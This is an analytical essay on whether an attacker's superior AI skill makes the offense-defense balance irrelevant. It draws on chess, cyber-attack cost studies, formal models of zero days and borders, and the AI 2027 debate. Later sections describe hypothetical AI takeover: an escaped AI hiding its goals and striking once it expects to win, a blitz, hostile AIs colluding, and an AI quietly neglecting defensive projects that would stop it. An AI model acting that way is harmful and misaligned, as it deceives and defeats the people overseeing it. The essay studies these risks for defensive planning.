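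The handicap needed to offset a program's skill later grew. The volunteers who develop another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions specifically to play without a knight, a rook or a queen, and the knight version has beaten grandmasters in fast games. A standard program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a knight down it rates every position as lost and has no good way to choose among them. The newer versions steer toward positions in which a human is likely to go wrong. They gain by exploiting mistakes, as the American tanks did in the desert, and they gain most when the human has little time to think.

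But even a queen is a small share of a chess army. All the pieces except the king add up to 39 points, so a program without its queen still has 30, and its opponent has only a 1.3 to one advantage in resources. Without a knight, the advantage is 1.08 to one. The ratio grows as the players exchange pieces. If each side gives up 30 points, a lead of 39 to 36 becomes 9 to 6, which is why the player with more material usually wants to trade. Chess games at odds therefore match a huge difference in skill against a small difference in resources, the reverse of Arreguín-Toft's wars.

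Some resource deficits are also too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A chess program left with only its king can't checkmate anyone, however well it plays, though it might draw against a beginner.

Chess also helps the weaker player because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. The program cannot hide an attack, persuade its opponent to resign, or invent a new piece. The army of twenty with aircraft won by doing something the castle's builders had not imagined, which chess doesn't allow. If an AI's advantage lies partly in finding such moves, results from games played at odds will understate that advantage.

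### What AI attack and defense cost

Of these four sources, only cybersecurity research measures spending by AI systems themselves. Its figures go out of date within months because each new model usually does more for the same money.

On the defensive side, the US military's research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

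A few months later, Anthropic reported on the cost of attack in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025). Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer digital money, so the value of a flaw to an attacker can be measured in dollars. In a simulation, AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws and found two new ones, from which a thief could have taken $3,694. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found.

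That attacker would barely have broken even. But a defender could also have checked one contract before publishing it for about $1.22, while a thief who didn't know where the flaws were had to pay for thousands of searches that found nothing. Whether this favors defense depends on how many owners run the check. If nobody does, the attacker collects from every flawed contract. The study found that a successful attack took about 70 percent less computing after four generations of Anthropic's models, so the same budget bought more than three times as many attacks.

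These prices cover finding a flaw, which is only part of a break-in. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI system found nine real weaknesses and outperformed nine of the ten people. It cost about $18 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional, which is an efficiency factor of a little over three on price alone. However, the university had agreed to the test, and its staff did not try to stop the intruders as they would have in a real attack.

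*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the clearest comparison of resources with skill. The institute built a simulated company network that an intruder could take over in 32 steps. It varied the model and the number of tokens, or units of text, that the model could process, which largely determines the cost. At 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times as many tokens raised its average by up to 59 percent.

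For the newer model, a 59 percent gain from a tenfold increase in tokens would be nearly six steps. If every tenfold increase adds about that many, the improvement from 1.7 to 9.8 steps over eighteen months of better models was equivalent to roughly a 25-fold increase in tokens. This estimate is rough because the older model might have gained fewer steps from extra tokens, in which case matching the improvement would have taken an even larger increase.

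In that study, the best single attempt reached 22 of the 32 steps. Within weeks the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, so any claim about what AI attackers can't do was soon out of date. But the simulated network had no security staff watching it, and an attacker that sets off alarms in a real company may not get a second attempt. The tests measure how far an attacker can get on a given budget against an undefended network, not how much it must spend to beat a defender who is also spending.

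### How steadily skill replaces resources

Skill has replaced resources at the steadiest rate in the simulated company network. There, multiplying the token budget by a given factor added roughly the same number of steps each time, so the advantage of a better model can be calculated as a multiple of the budget. Limiting an AI's computing power therefore helps less than it seems to. Cutting the newer model's budget from 100 million tokens to 10 million would reduce its progress by about six steps, which a somewhat better model could make up.

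In chess, the exchange rate between skill and resources held only for a given program, and programmers changed what a knight was worth by training a program to exploit human weaknesses. At 73 Easting there was hardly a rate, because the Americans' advantage was overwhelming when the Iraqis made either of two mistakes and mostly disappeared when they made neither. Wars between states give no rate, because nobody has measured the two sides' skill on a common scale and the stronger side often stopped before using its full strength.

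Each record also leaves out much of the asymmetry that worries people about AI. The wars in Arreguín-Toft's list have a gap of at least five to one by his measure, and the chess games involve even smaller differences in material. Biddle's attackers had better equipment and training, but other people had designed the equipment and an enemy could have copied the training. The AI systems in the cyber tests faced either no defender or one who had agreed to let them in.

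Extrapolating from gaps of this size to much larger ones is unreliable even when the data are good. Suppose the wars had all been fought at ten to one, with the weaker side winning 28.5 percent, the figure in Arreguin-Toft's book. The basic Tullock contest fits that result if the defender's advantage, θ, is about 4. The more decisive contest, which squares each side's resources, fits it equally well if θ is about 40. No number of wars fought at ten to one could show which is right, but at 1,000 to one the basic contest gives the weaker side one chance in 250 and the more decisive one gives it one in 25,000.

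## Defenses that extra spending cannot break

In a Tullock contest, spending more always improves an attacker's chance of winning, so a rich enough attacker can overcome any defense. But in two of the specific kinds of conflict that Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled, extra spending eventually gains the attacker nothing. They studied what happens when both sides invest more, not what an attacker with unlimited resources could achieve, but their formulas also cover that case.

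### Searching for the same flaws

Their cyberattack model is about zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found but the software's maintainers have not. A system contains N flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker gains a zero day only by finding a flaw the defender has missed.

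An attacker that invests A finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. A defender that invests D misses N − min(N, D) of them. Because both search at random, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is the number it missed divided by N. The attacker's expected number of zero days is therefore

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose the system has 10 flaws and each unit of investment finds one. The defender invests 5 and repairs the five flaws it finds. An attacker that invests 2 finds two flaws, and on average one of them is still open. An attacker that invests 10 finds all ten, so it has five zero days. An attacker that invests 10,000 also has five, because there are no more flaws to find.

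Whether this ceiling protects anyone depends on how many flaws an attack requires, and a ceiling of five is no protection if one flaw is enough. To expect to find one zero day, the attacker must invest 2 against a defender that has invested 5, a cost ratio of 0.4, and 10 against a defender that has invested 9, a ratio of 1.1. If the defender invests more than 9, no investment is enough and the ratio has no finite value. The ratio is still only 1.1 just before that point, so a defender who measured it and knew that the attacker was a thousand times richer might give up when finding one more flaw would have made it safe.

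A defender that invests 9.9 leaves one flaw open about one time in ten, and an attacker with unlimited spending will find it whenever it exists. Only a complete search removes that risk. But many attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, for example, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack on the ten-flaw system needed four, the defender could stop it by finding seven. Layered software makes the defender's task easier still. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox browser runs each website in a sealed-off process, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the barrier around the process. Defenders who found every flaw in either part would block that route.

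### Holding a line

In the ground invasion model, an attacker tries to break through a defended border at any of N points, and needs B times the defender's force at a point to succeed there. Neither side can usefully put more than M units of force at one point, because troops crowded any closer get in one another's way and are easy targets for artillery. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the limit of M.

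At each point, the force that gets through is the attacker's force there minus B times the defender's, or nothing if that is negative. An attacker with enough troops to fill every point therefore gets through

N × max(0, M − B × min(M, D/N)).

Suppose a border has 10 points, each with room for at most 1 unit of force, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units. A defender with 4 units can place 0.4 at each point, which stops 0.8 of the attacker's force there. An attacker with 10 units fills every point and gets 0.2 through at each, or 2 in total. An attacker with 10,000 units also gets 2 through, because the other 9,990 don't fit at the border. If the defender has 5 units, it can stop a full unit at each point, so no attacker can break through, whatever its size.

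In the model, the defender needs only half the troops that would fill the line, because its advantage in each battle makes up the rest. Having that many troops also makes deception about the place of attack useless. Before the 1944 Normandy landings, a long Allied disinformation campaign led Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe think much larger forces on both sides would have let Germany hold every site it considered plausible, although the Allies were already short of room on one of their beaches.

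This ceiling is less solid than the one for software flaws, because the model allows only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change how the balance shifts as both sides grow, but they had not explored this in depth. Against an attacker with unlimited reserves, more rounds do change the result. Under the model's rule for losses, when one unit of attackers meets half a unit of defenders, both are destroyed. A second wave then finds the point empty, unless the defender also has reserves. A repaired software flaw stays repaired no matter how many times an attacker tries to exploit it.

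### Why missiles have no ceiling

Missile defense has no ceiling even in a single round. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, a ship divides its D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. If D/A is a whole number, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

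Suppose 1,000 missiles approach a ship with 20 interceptors that each succeed half the time. The interceptors destroy about 10 missiles, and about 990 get past. With 10,000 missiles, about 9,990 get past. The attacker also gains when both sides grow equally. When 20 missiles meet 20 interceptors, about 10 get past, and when 1,000 meet 1,000, about 500 do. The ship needs about 10,000 interceptors to let only one of 1,000 missiles past, and more than 130,000 to let only one of 10,000 past.

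Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the difference with a general model. In it, an attack surface is the set of possible ways in, and each side covers some of them, up to a maximum level. The defender gains the advantage at high investment if four conditions hold.

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has covered a way in as fully as it can, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every way in fully.
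- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker has much better coverage than the defender in at least one place and can succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense has local superiority, since an interceptor that hits its missile stops it, but it lacks saturation. To make up for their misses, interceptors would have to form something like a solid wall around a ship, and they would start destroying one another long before that. The ship can also carry only a limited number. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation by drones plausible but far from certain.

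### Growing together and growing apart

The four conditions together produce what Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides invest little, the defender has gaps almost everywhere, and extra investment helps the attacker find and use them. When both invest a lot, few gaps remain, and further investment closes them. The figures below, calculated from the two formulas, compare an attacker that matches the defender's investment with one that has unlimited resources.

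| Defender's investment | Zero days, equal attacker | Zero days, unlimited attacker | Force through, equal attacker | Force through, unlimited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with unlimited resources already covers every way in, so the early phase that helps attackers disappears. Only the defender's coverage can still change, and each added unit of defense makes the attack less successful. Superior resources help the attacker less as the defender's coverage grows, and not at all once it is complete.

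Garfinkel and Dafoe expected AI tools that find flaws to act like extra investment on both sides, which would favor attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. They also thought such tools might lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help defenders. But this overlap helps only if the attacker misses some flaws, because an attacker that finds them all has every flaw the defender missed.

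### When the attacker has a longer list

All of this assumes that both sides draw on the same list. The defender may not have found every flaw yet, but it could find any of them by searching longer. A superhuman attacker might find flaws that no amount of human effort would turn up. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not consider this case, but a small extension of their formula covers it. Let the defender be able to find N_D flaws, and let the attacker be able to find those and others, N_A in all. The expected number of zero days becomes

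E[S] = min(N_A, A) × (N_A − min(N_D, D)) / N_A.

When the two lists are the same length, this is the original formula. Suppose the defender can find 10 flaws and has repaired all of them.

| Flaws the attacker can find | Zero days for an unlimited attacker | Investment needed to expect one zero day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No amount is enough | No finite value |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
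| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 990 | About 1 | 0.1 |

With two extra flaws on the attacker's list, a perfect defense becomes one that costs less to break than it cost to build, and more spending can't restore it. An attacker with 12 flaws on its list needs 6 units to break the defense whether the defender spends 10 units or 60. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's falls from 0.6 to 0.1 only because the defender has wasted 50 units.

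Running more copies or a faster mind of the same kind mainly lets the attacker finish the shared list sooner. Only an attacker that can recognize flaws its opponents can't, roughly what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, has a longer list. The castle's builders, for example, did not have attack by aircraft on their list.

In the ground invasion model, greater skill can break a defense that extra spending cannot, if the limit on crowding applies to soldiers or vehicles. An attacker whose troops are more effective can then bring more fighting power to each point than the defender can. When the required advantage is two to one, an attacker whose troops are more than twice as effective beats even a defender that has filled the whole line, which no amount of spending could do in a single round.

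Defenders can sometimes close ways in that they don't know about. Taking a machine off the network blocks every attack that needs the connection, including those nobody has thought of. Deleting an old feature from a program removes any flaws in that feature. These measures don't require finding the flaws first, and they work just as well against a more intelligent opponent, though the defender gives up some convenience or function. Defenders may also have access that an attacker lacks, such as to the source code of private software. The limit on what extra spending can achieve holds as long as defenders know every way in that the attacker knows.

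### Whether defenders can finish the list

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thinks the list of vulnerabilities is both shared and finite. Firefox 150, released in 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had seen no vulnerability that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it rejects the prediction that future models will find flaws beyond human understanding. Programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it works, and Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite".

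There are two reasons for caution. Mozilla had already fixed 22 flaws in Firefox after scanning it with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If the team had stopped there, it might have thought few flaws remained, but a better model found more than ten times as many. The two searches may have differed in scope, but the number of flaws a defender can find depends on its tools. Flaws are also easier to understand once someone has pointed them out, so experts who could follow all 271 might not have found them on their own.

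The program curl, which transfers data over networks and runs on more than 20 billion installations, seems closer to having no vulnerabilities left to find. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the program's lead developer, describes the same model's search through about 176,000 lines of code. The model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and the developer thought new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find. All the flaws that AI had reported were of known kinds. But more reports arrived while the developer was still writing, and few programs have received as much scrutiny as curl.

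The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and more numerous. This is good evidence about current models, but they find roughly what the best human researchers could, so we can't infer from it what a much more capable attacker would find.

### Proving that there is nothing to find

Formal verification could make it irrelevant how many attacks the attacker can think of. Programmers state precisely what a program must do, write a mathematical proof that it does so, and have a computer check the proof. If the proof is sound, it rules out every violation of the stated requirement, including those that only a superhuman attacker would notice.

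*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test of this idea. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The tester removed the proofs so that an attacking AI agent would not see them and give up early, then had the agent feed the program malformed files. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

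It did find two bugs elsewhere. One made the program crash when it opened certain archive files, in a part that nobody had verified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a 156-byte file could trigger it. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked. Proofs also cover only the properties that someone thought to require. One of the main theorems guarantees that the program can restore any file it has compressed, up to a size limit, but that alone proves nothing about a file that an attacker has built by hand.

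Proof checkers have flaws too. In July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) described one that a malicious program could use to make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notes, such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, and the recommended method for checking suspicious proofs was unaffected. Later Lean release notes list fixes for other flaws that did affect that method, unless the user also ran an outside checker.

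Even an independent checker may not catch a false proof. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) described a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Lean's checker and an independent one both accepted it, and a researcher traced the trick three days after it appeared. Anyone who read the proof could see that it was a cheat, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a forum post about a bet. The bet is on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. The risk to defenders is greatest if the proofs come from the AI they are defending against.

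Verification is still useful because it narrows the search for flaws from the whole program to the runtime, the checker and the list of requirements, where defenders can concentrate their effort. But proofs about software also assume that the hardware works correctly, and an attacker that understood chips better than their designers might look for flaws there first.

### New flaws and slow repairs

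Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. But new features, suppliers' updates and new employees all create openings, and repairs can introduce new flaws, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes in a footnote. Whether defenders can fix every flaw therefore depends on how fast new ones appear.

If five new flaws appear each week and each stays open for two weeks, about ten are open at any time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attack surface this way. If AI makes attack and defense four times as fast, and flaws also appear four times as fast, the number open doesn't change, although attackers exploit them four times as often. If only the attackers have AI, the number grows. With 20 new flaws a week, each staying open for two weeks, 40 would be open at once.

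*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also accounts for attackers' growing activity around each flaw, which makes the outcome more precarious. Suppose attacks on each open flaw double every week, and defenders close half of the open flaws in the same time. The weekly number of attacks on a given batch of flaws then never falls, so the total grows without limit. If attacks on each flaw doubled every two weeks instead, the weekly number would shrink by about 30 percent a week and the total would be finite.

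In that model, defenders must both discover flaws and patch them, and each step must outpace the attackers' growth. Speeding up both sides in the same proportion can therefore still turn a finite number of attacks into an unlimited one, because the slower defensive step becomes the bottleneck. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery can't keep up. Real attacks can't be unlimited because the number of machines is finite, but the warning applies to a company that buys an AI to write patches without also finding flaws sooner.

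Many organizations are slow to install available fixes. *Uplifted Attackers* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Bono doubts that even well-run companies can catch up by attacking their own systems with AI and fixing what it finds. An attacker can adapt at once, while a defender has to make each change without interrupting service or breaking other software.

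People's susceptibility to deception is even harder to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and similar attacks for future work, and it is unclear what saturation would mean there. A company can train its staff to recognize familiar kinds of fraudulent email, but a superhuman attacker could invent a new pretext for each employee. The best defense is probably to limit what any one employee can give away, for example by requiring two people to approve a large payment.

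### Biology

*AI Safety Paradox*, a short essay, extends the case for defense from computers to disease. A defender with budget B can cover B/c lines of attack, where c is the cost of defending against each one. As AI makes intelligence cheaper, c falls, until B/c exceeds the number of attacks that exist. With $1 million, a defender could cover 10,000 lines of attack at $100 each, or a million at $1 each. The essay puts the number of viable viruses that could attack humans at about 40,000, but this figure comes from an AI agent's analysis and deserves little weight.

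The essay notes that its argument fails if the number of attacks is infinite or if costs fall only for attackers. The argument can also fail when the number of attacks is finite and costs fall for defenders too. Cheap intelligence might make it almost free to design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. If that cost $100 million per vaccine, covering 40,000 viruses would cost $4 trillion, while an attacker needs to make only one virus.

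The essay considers the objection that an AI could design a virus that spreads unnoticed for years and then kills everyone. It replies that the same AI could design an equally extraordinary vaccine, but this works only if the defenders have the AI. If only the attacker has it, the attacker may think of many more possible diseases than humans can. Mozilla thought people could find the weaknesses an AI could find in Firefox because they had built it in parts they could understand. Nobody built the immune system that way, so biologists have less reason to expect that they could find every weakness an AI could.

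## The argument that the balance becomes irrelevant, premise by premise

The offense-defense balance may seem irrelevant against an attacker that can invent diseases no human would think of. The footnote in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* that calls the framework "less relevant" gives only one reason, the AI's technological advantage. Other writers have made stronger claims about how such a conflict would end. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to take complete control of the world. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, and that people can be confident of this without knowing how it would win. Similarly, an amateur can be sure of losing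 to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves.

These authors are predicting a winner, not criticizing a ratio. But their prediction supports an argument against using the ratio, which has four premises:

1. The AI will have an overwhelming advantage in resources, skill or both.
2. The defenders will have no comparable AI.
3. With an advantage that large, the AI will win whatever the offense-defense balance is.
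4. If the balance does not affect who wins, it is irrelevant.

### When the AI's advantage would arrive

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they acted together. But building and running that many AIs would take time, and people could see it happening. An AI that was more skilled than people might have its advantage from the start.

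A newly escaped AI would probably be very skilled but have few resources. Suppose it controls $1 million worth of computing, and people have spent $100 billion on the defenses between it and its goal. Attackers only as skilled as the defenders would need to spend three times as much, or $300 billion. If each dollar the AI spends achieves as much as a thousand of theirs, it needs $300 million, which is 300 times what it has. If its resources double every four months, it will need about 33 months to catch up. Until then, the offense-defense balance matters as much as it would between two neighboring states.

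A patient AI would wait until it had an overwhelming advantage, so the attacks people face might all come from AIs that already have one. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* takes this possibility seriously. In one of its two scenarios, an AI works its way into the economy, the government and perhaps the military, hides its goals, gains control of factories and robots, and strikes once it expects to win. A better balance would not stop such an AI, but the AI would have to avoid detection for longer.

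The other scenario is a "blitz" by an AI that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It attacks during or soon after its development, perhaps by shutting down power grids and banks, or by blackmailing people into working for it. It might act early because it expects its developer to delete it, because it wants something short of control over the whole world, or because it overestimates its chances. Against such an attacker, an ordinary improvement in defense could determine whether the attack succeeds.

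An AI also has to turn its skill into something physical before it can defeat an army. In the July 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, JS Denain and Anson Ho criticize predictions that automated research will quickly produce nanotechnology or swarms of solar collectors around the sun. They think such predictions are often based only on AI models getting better and leave out how hard the technology would be to build. They recommend exploratory engineering, which uses known science to work out what machines are possible and what it would take to make them. Until someone does this for the weapons an AI might want, nobody can tell whether the AI would have the equivalent of aircraft against a castle in its first month or its tenth year.

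An overwhelming advantage therefore seems plausible if a hostile AI survives and keeps growing, but much less so on the day it escapes.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The second premise has drawn the most debate. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worse ending, an AI that has won control of much of the economy kills nearly everyone in 2030. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost the whole population, triggers them with a chemical spray, and kills the survivors with drones.

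Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives enormous new powers to the leading AI and almost none to anyone else, even though it includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in people's buildings.

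Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that detecting infections immediately could cut it by a factor of 3, and that modestly boosting people's immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined 18-fold reduction would stop every airborne disease that exists today, even measles. But an AI could design a more contagious disease. If each infected person would normally infect 50 others, an 18-fold reduction would still leave almost three new infections per person, and the epidemic would grow. Buterin says his figures are far below what is theoretically possible, and that machines that sequence viruses in the environment would make it hard for any new disease to spread unnoticed.

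Buterin makes the same argument about software and persuasion. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, he thinks AI that finds software flaws will favor defenders in the end, as long as developers have it too. He also thinks a person facing a superhuman persuader would fare better with an AI adviser, even one slightly weaker than the persuader. For all this to work, he says, the hostile AI must not control everyone who provides physical security, be able to hack all the other defenses at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

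Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan, such as the biological attack, but doubts that one would exist in time. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. He also argues that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the factories of the United States and China.

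Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed fine because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He and Kokotajlo may be assuming different speeds of growth. If a defender follows the same path of growth as the attacker six months later, the gap in power between them depends on how fast both are growing.

| Defender's delay | Attacker's advantage if power doubles every four months | If it doubles every month | If it doubles every week |
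|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 3 times | 128 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | about 8,000 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | about 67 million times |

With a balance of 3, a defender six months behind is barely safe in the slowest case and far outmatched in the fastest. A balance of 100 would protect it even if power doubled every month. A forecast that leaves out the size of the lead, the speed of growth or the balance could be badly wrong.

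### How far apart the leading AIs are

Currently, no company stays ahead for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's news report on this finding, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, adds that the top position changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that a typical model held it for about seven weeks.

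The leaders were still close in late 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, all three companies released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Defenders can get a fairly good model without access to a leading company's best one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six or seven months. A hospital or a small country could defend itself with an AI only a few months out of date, if it had the computers and staff to use it.

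A defender whose AI is as good as the attacker's could still lose if its repairs reach users too slowly. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks by studying repairs that the developers had already made but that had not yet reached users.

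The close race among today's companies may not last if AI systems take over AI research. In the table above, a seven-week delay is harmless when power doubles every four months, but it gives the leader a 128-fold advantage when power doubles every week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI says people are still central to the research. While they are, every company has to wait for human researchers, which limits how quickly any can pull ahead. A company whose AI no longer needed them could use its lead to improve its AI faster, and its rivals might never catch up.

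The index also covers only models that Epoch has been able to score. Its table includes an unscored mathematics system that Google DeepMind had not released. An AI that escaped from a laboratory before release might be well ahead of anything the public or a government could use against it.

### Whether the defenders' AI would be on their side

A second AI of equal ability helps only if it does what its operators want. Kokotajlo's main objection to Buterin is that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the strongest rival is as dangerous as the leader. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that even hundreds of competing companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

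Hostile AIs might still oppose one another. Davidson suggested that one of them could betray the rest in exchange for a reward, and that people could make credible offers because they have courts and contracts. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the AIs would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains, since people probably wouldn't offer them a large share of the world's future resources. Thane Ruthenis argued that humans couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would break the deal once it no longer needed humans.

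Defenders might also depend on the attacker for their defensive research. Davidson proposed that human experts and the AI each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had left out, they would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replied that a hostile AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it, and that its developers would not agree that the omissions proved anything. He compared the situation to a company today that ignores outside experts' best ideas about its governance without causing a scandal.

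Yudkowsky asked a simpler question in the same discussion. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, why had nobody built an AI that could talk people out of delusions other AIs had encouraged, let alone built it first? This example shows that people may not build a defense even when the technology allows it.

The most influential case for expecting friendly AIs to keep up comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much. For example, if a hostile AI would grow rich by trading shares and buying computers, people with a loyal AI could do the same. The name comes from game theory, in which mathematicians prove some results by imagining that one player copies another's winning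 strategy. Christiano offered the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument and as a research goal, and he worried that some people would hand their resources to a hostile AI.

Wei Dai replied to Christiano that he doubted people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He added that an AI that always deferred to its users would inherit their mistakes, while a hostile AI would not. Christiano answered that people's own AI would learn from even smarter AIs, so it would recognize valuable resources as well as a hostile one could. He was describing an AI whose users ask it to gain power on their behalf. They would stay in control without choosing each step.

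Even if Christiano's assumption holds, it covers only influence, and an attacker may want destruction instead. Suppose friendly AIs control 90 percent of the world's computing and equally skilled hostile AIs control 10 percent. The hostile AIs then have one ninth of the friendly AIs' power, so they fail if the balance is above 0.11. The balance is likely to be above that if they try to outcompete everyone economically. But if it is 0.001 for an attack with a deadly disease, they have far more power than they need. Copying that attack would not help the defenders, because making a second plague does not protect anyone from the first. When skill is equal and the defenders have more resources, a low balance is the main thing that could let the attacker win, so the balance matters more here than in almost any other case.

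Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that defenders with loyal AIs and more resources could still lose to an AI out of human control, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them and people may refuse to take measures as drastic as their opponent's. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal reason. A hostile AI can break into computers, steal money and pay people to work for it, while the people who run a defensive AI have to obey the law. If the defensive AI worked for the police, it could act only after someone had committed a crime, and only within its own country, so it could not stop an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion or from abroad.

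Obeying the law has advantages too, such as legitimate funding, public trust and help from the authorities. But a legal limit can cancel a large advantage in resources. If defenders have ten times as many computers as the attacker but may use only one in twenty of them against it, they effectively have half as many.

### What makes an advantage decisive

The third premise can easily become circular. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is by definition large enough to win, and the size needed depends on the balance. An AI with four times the defenders' resources has a decisive advantage if the balance is 3 but not if it is 5. Anyone who says that an AI has a decisive advantage, and that the balance therefore doesn't matter, has already made an assumption about the balance.

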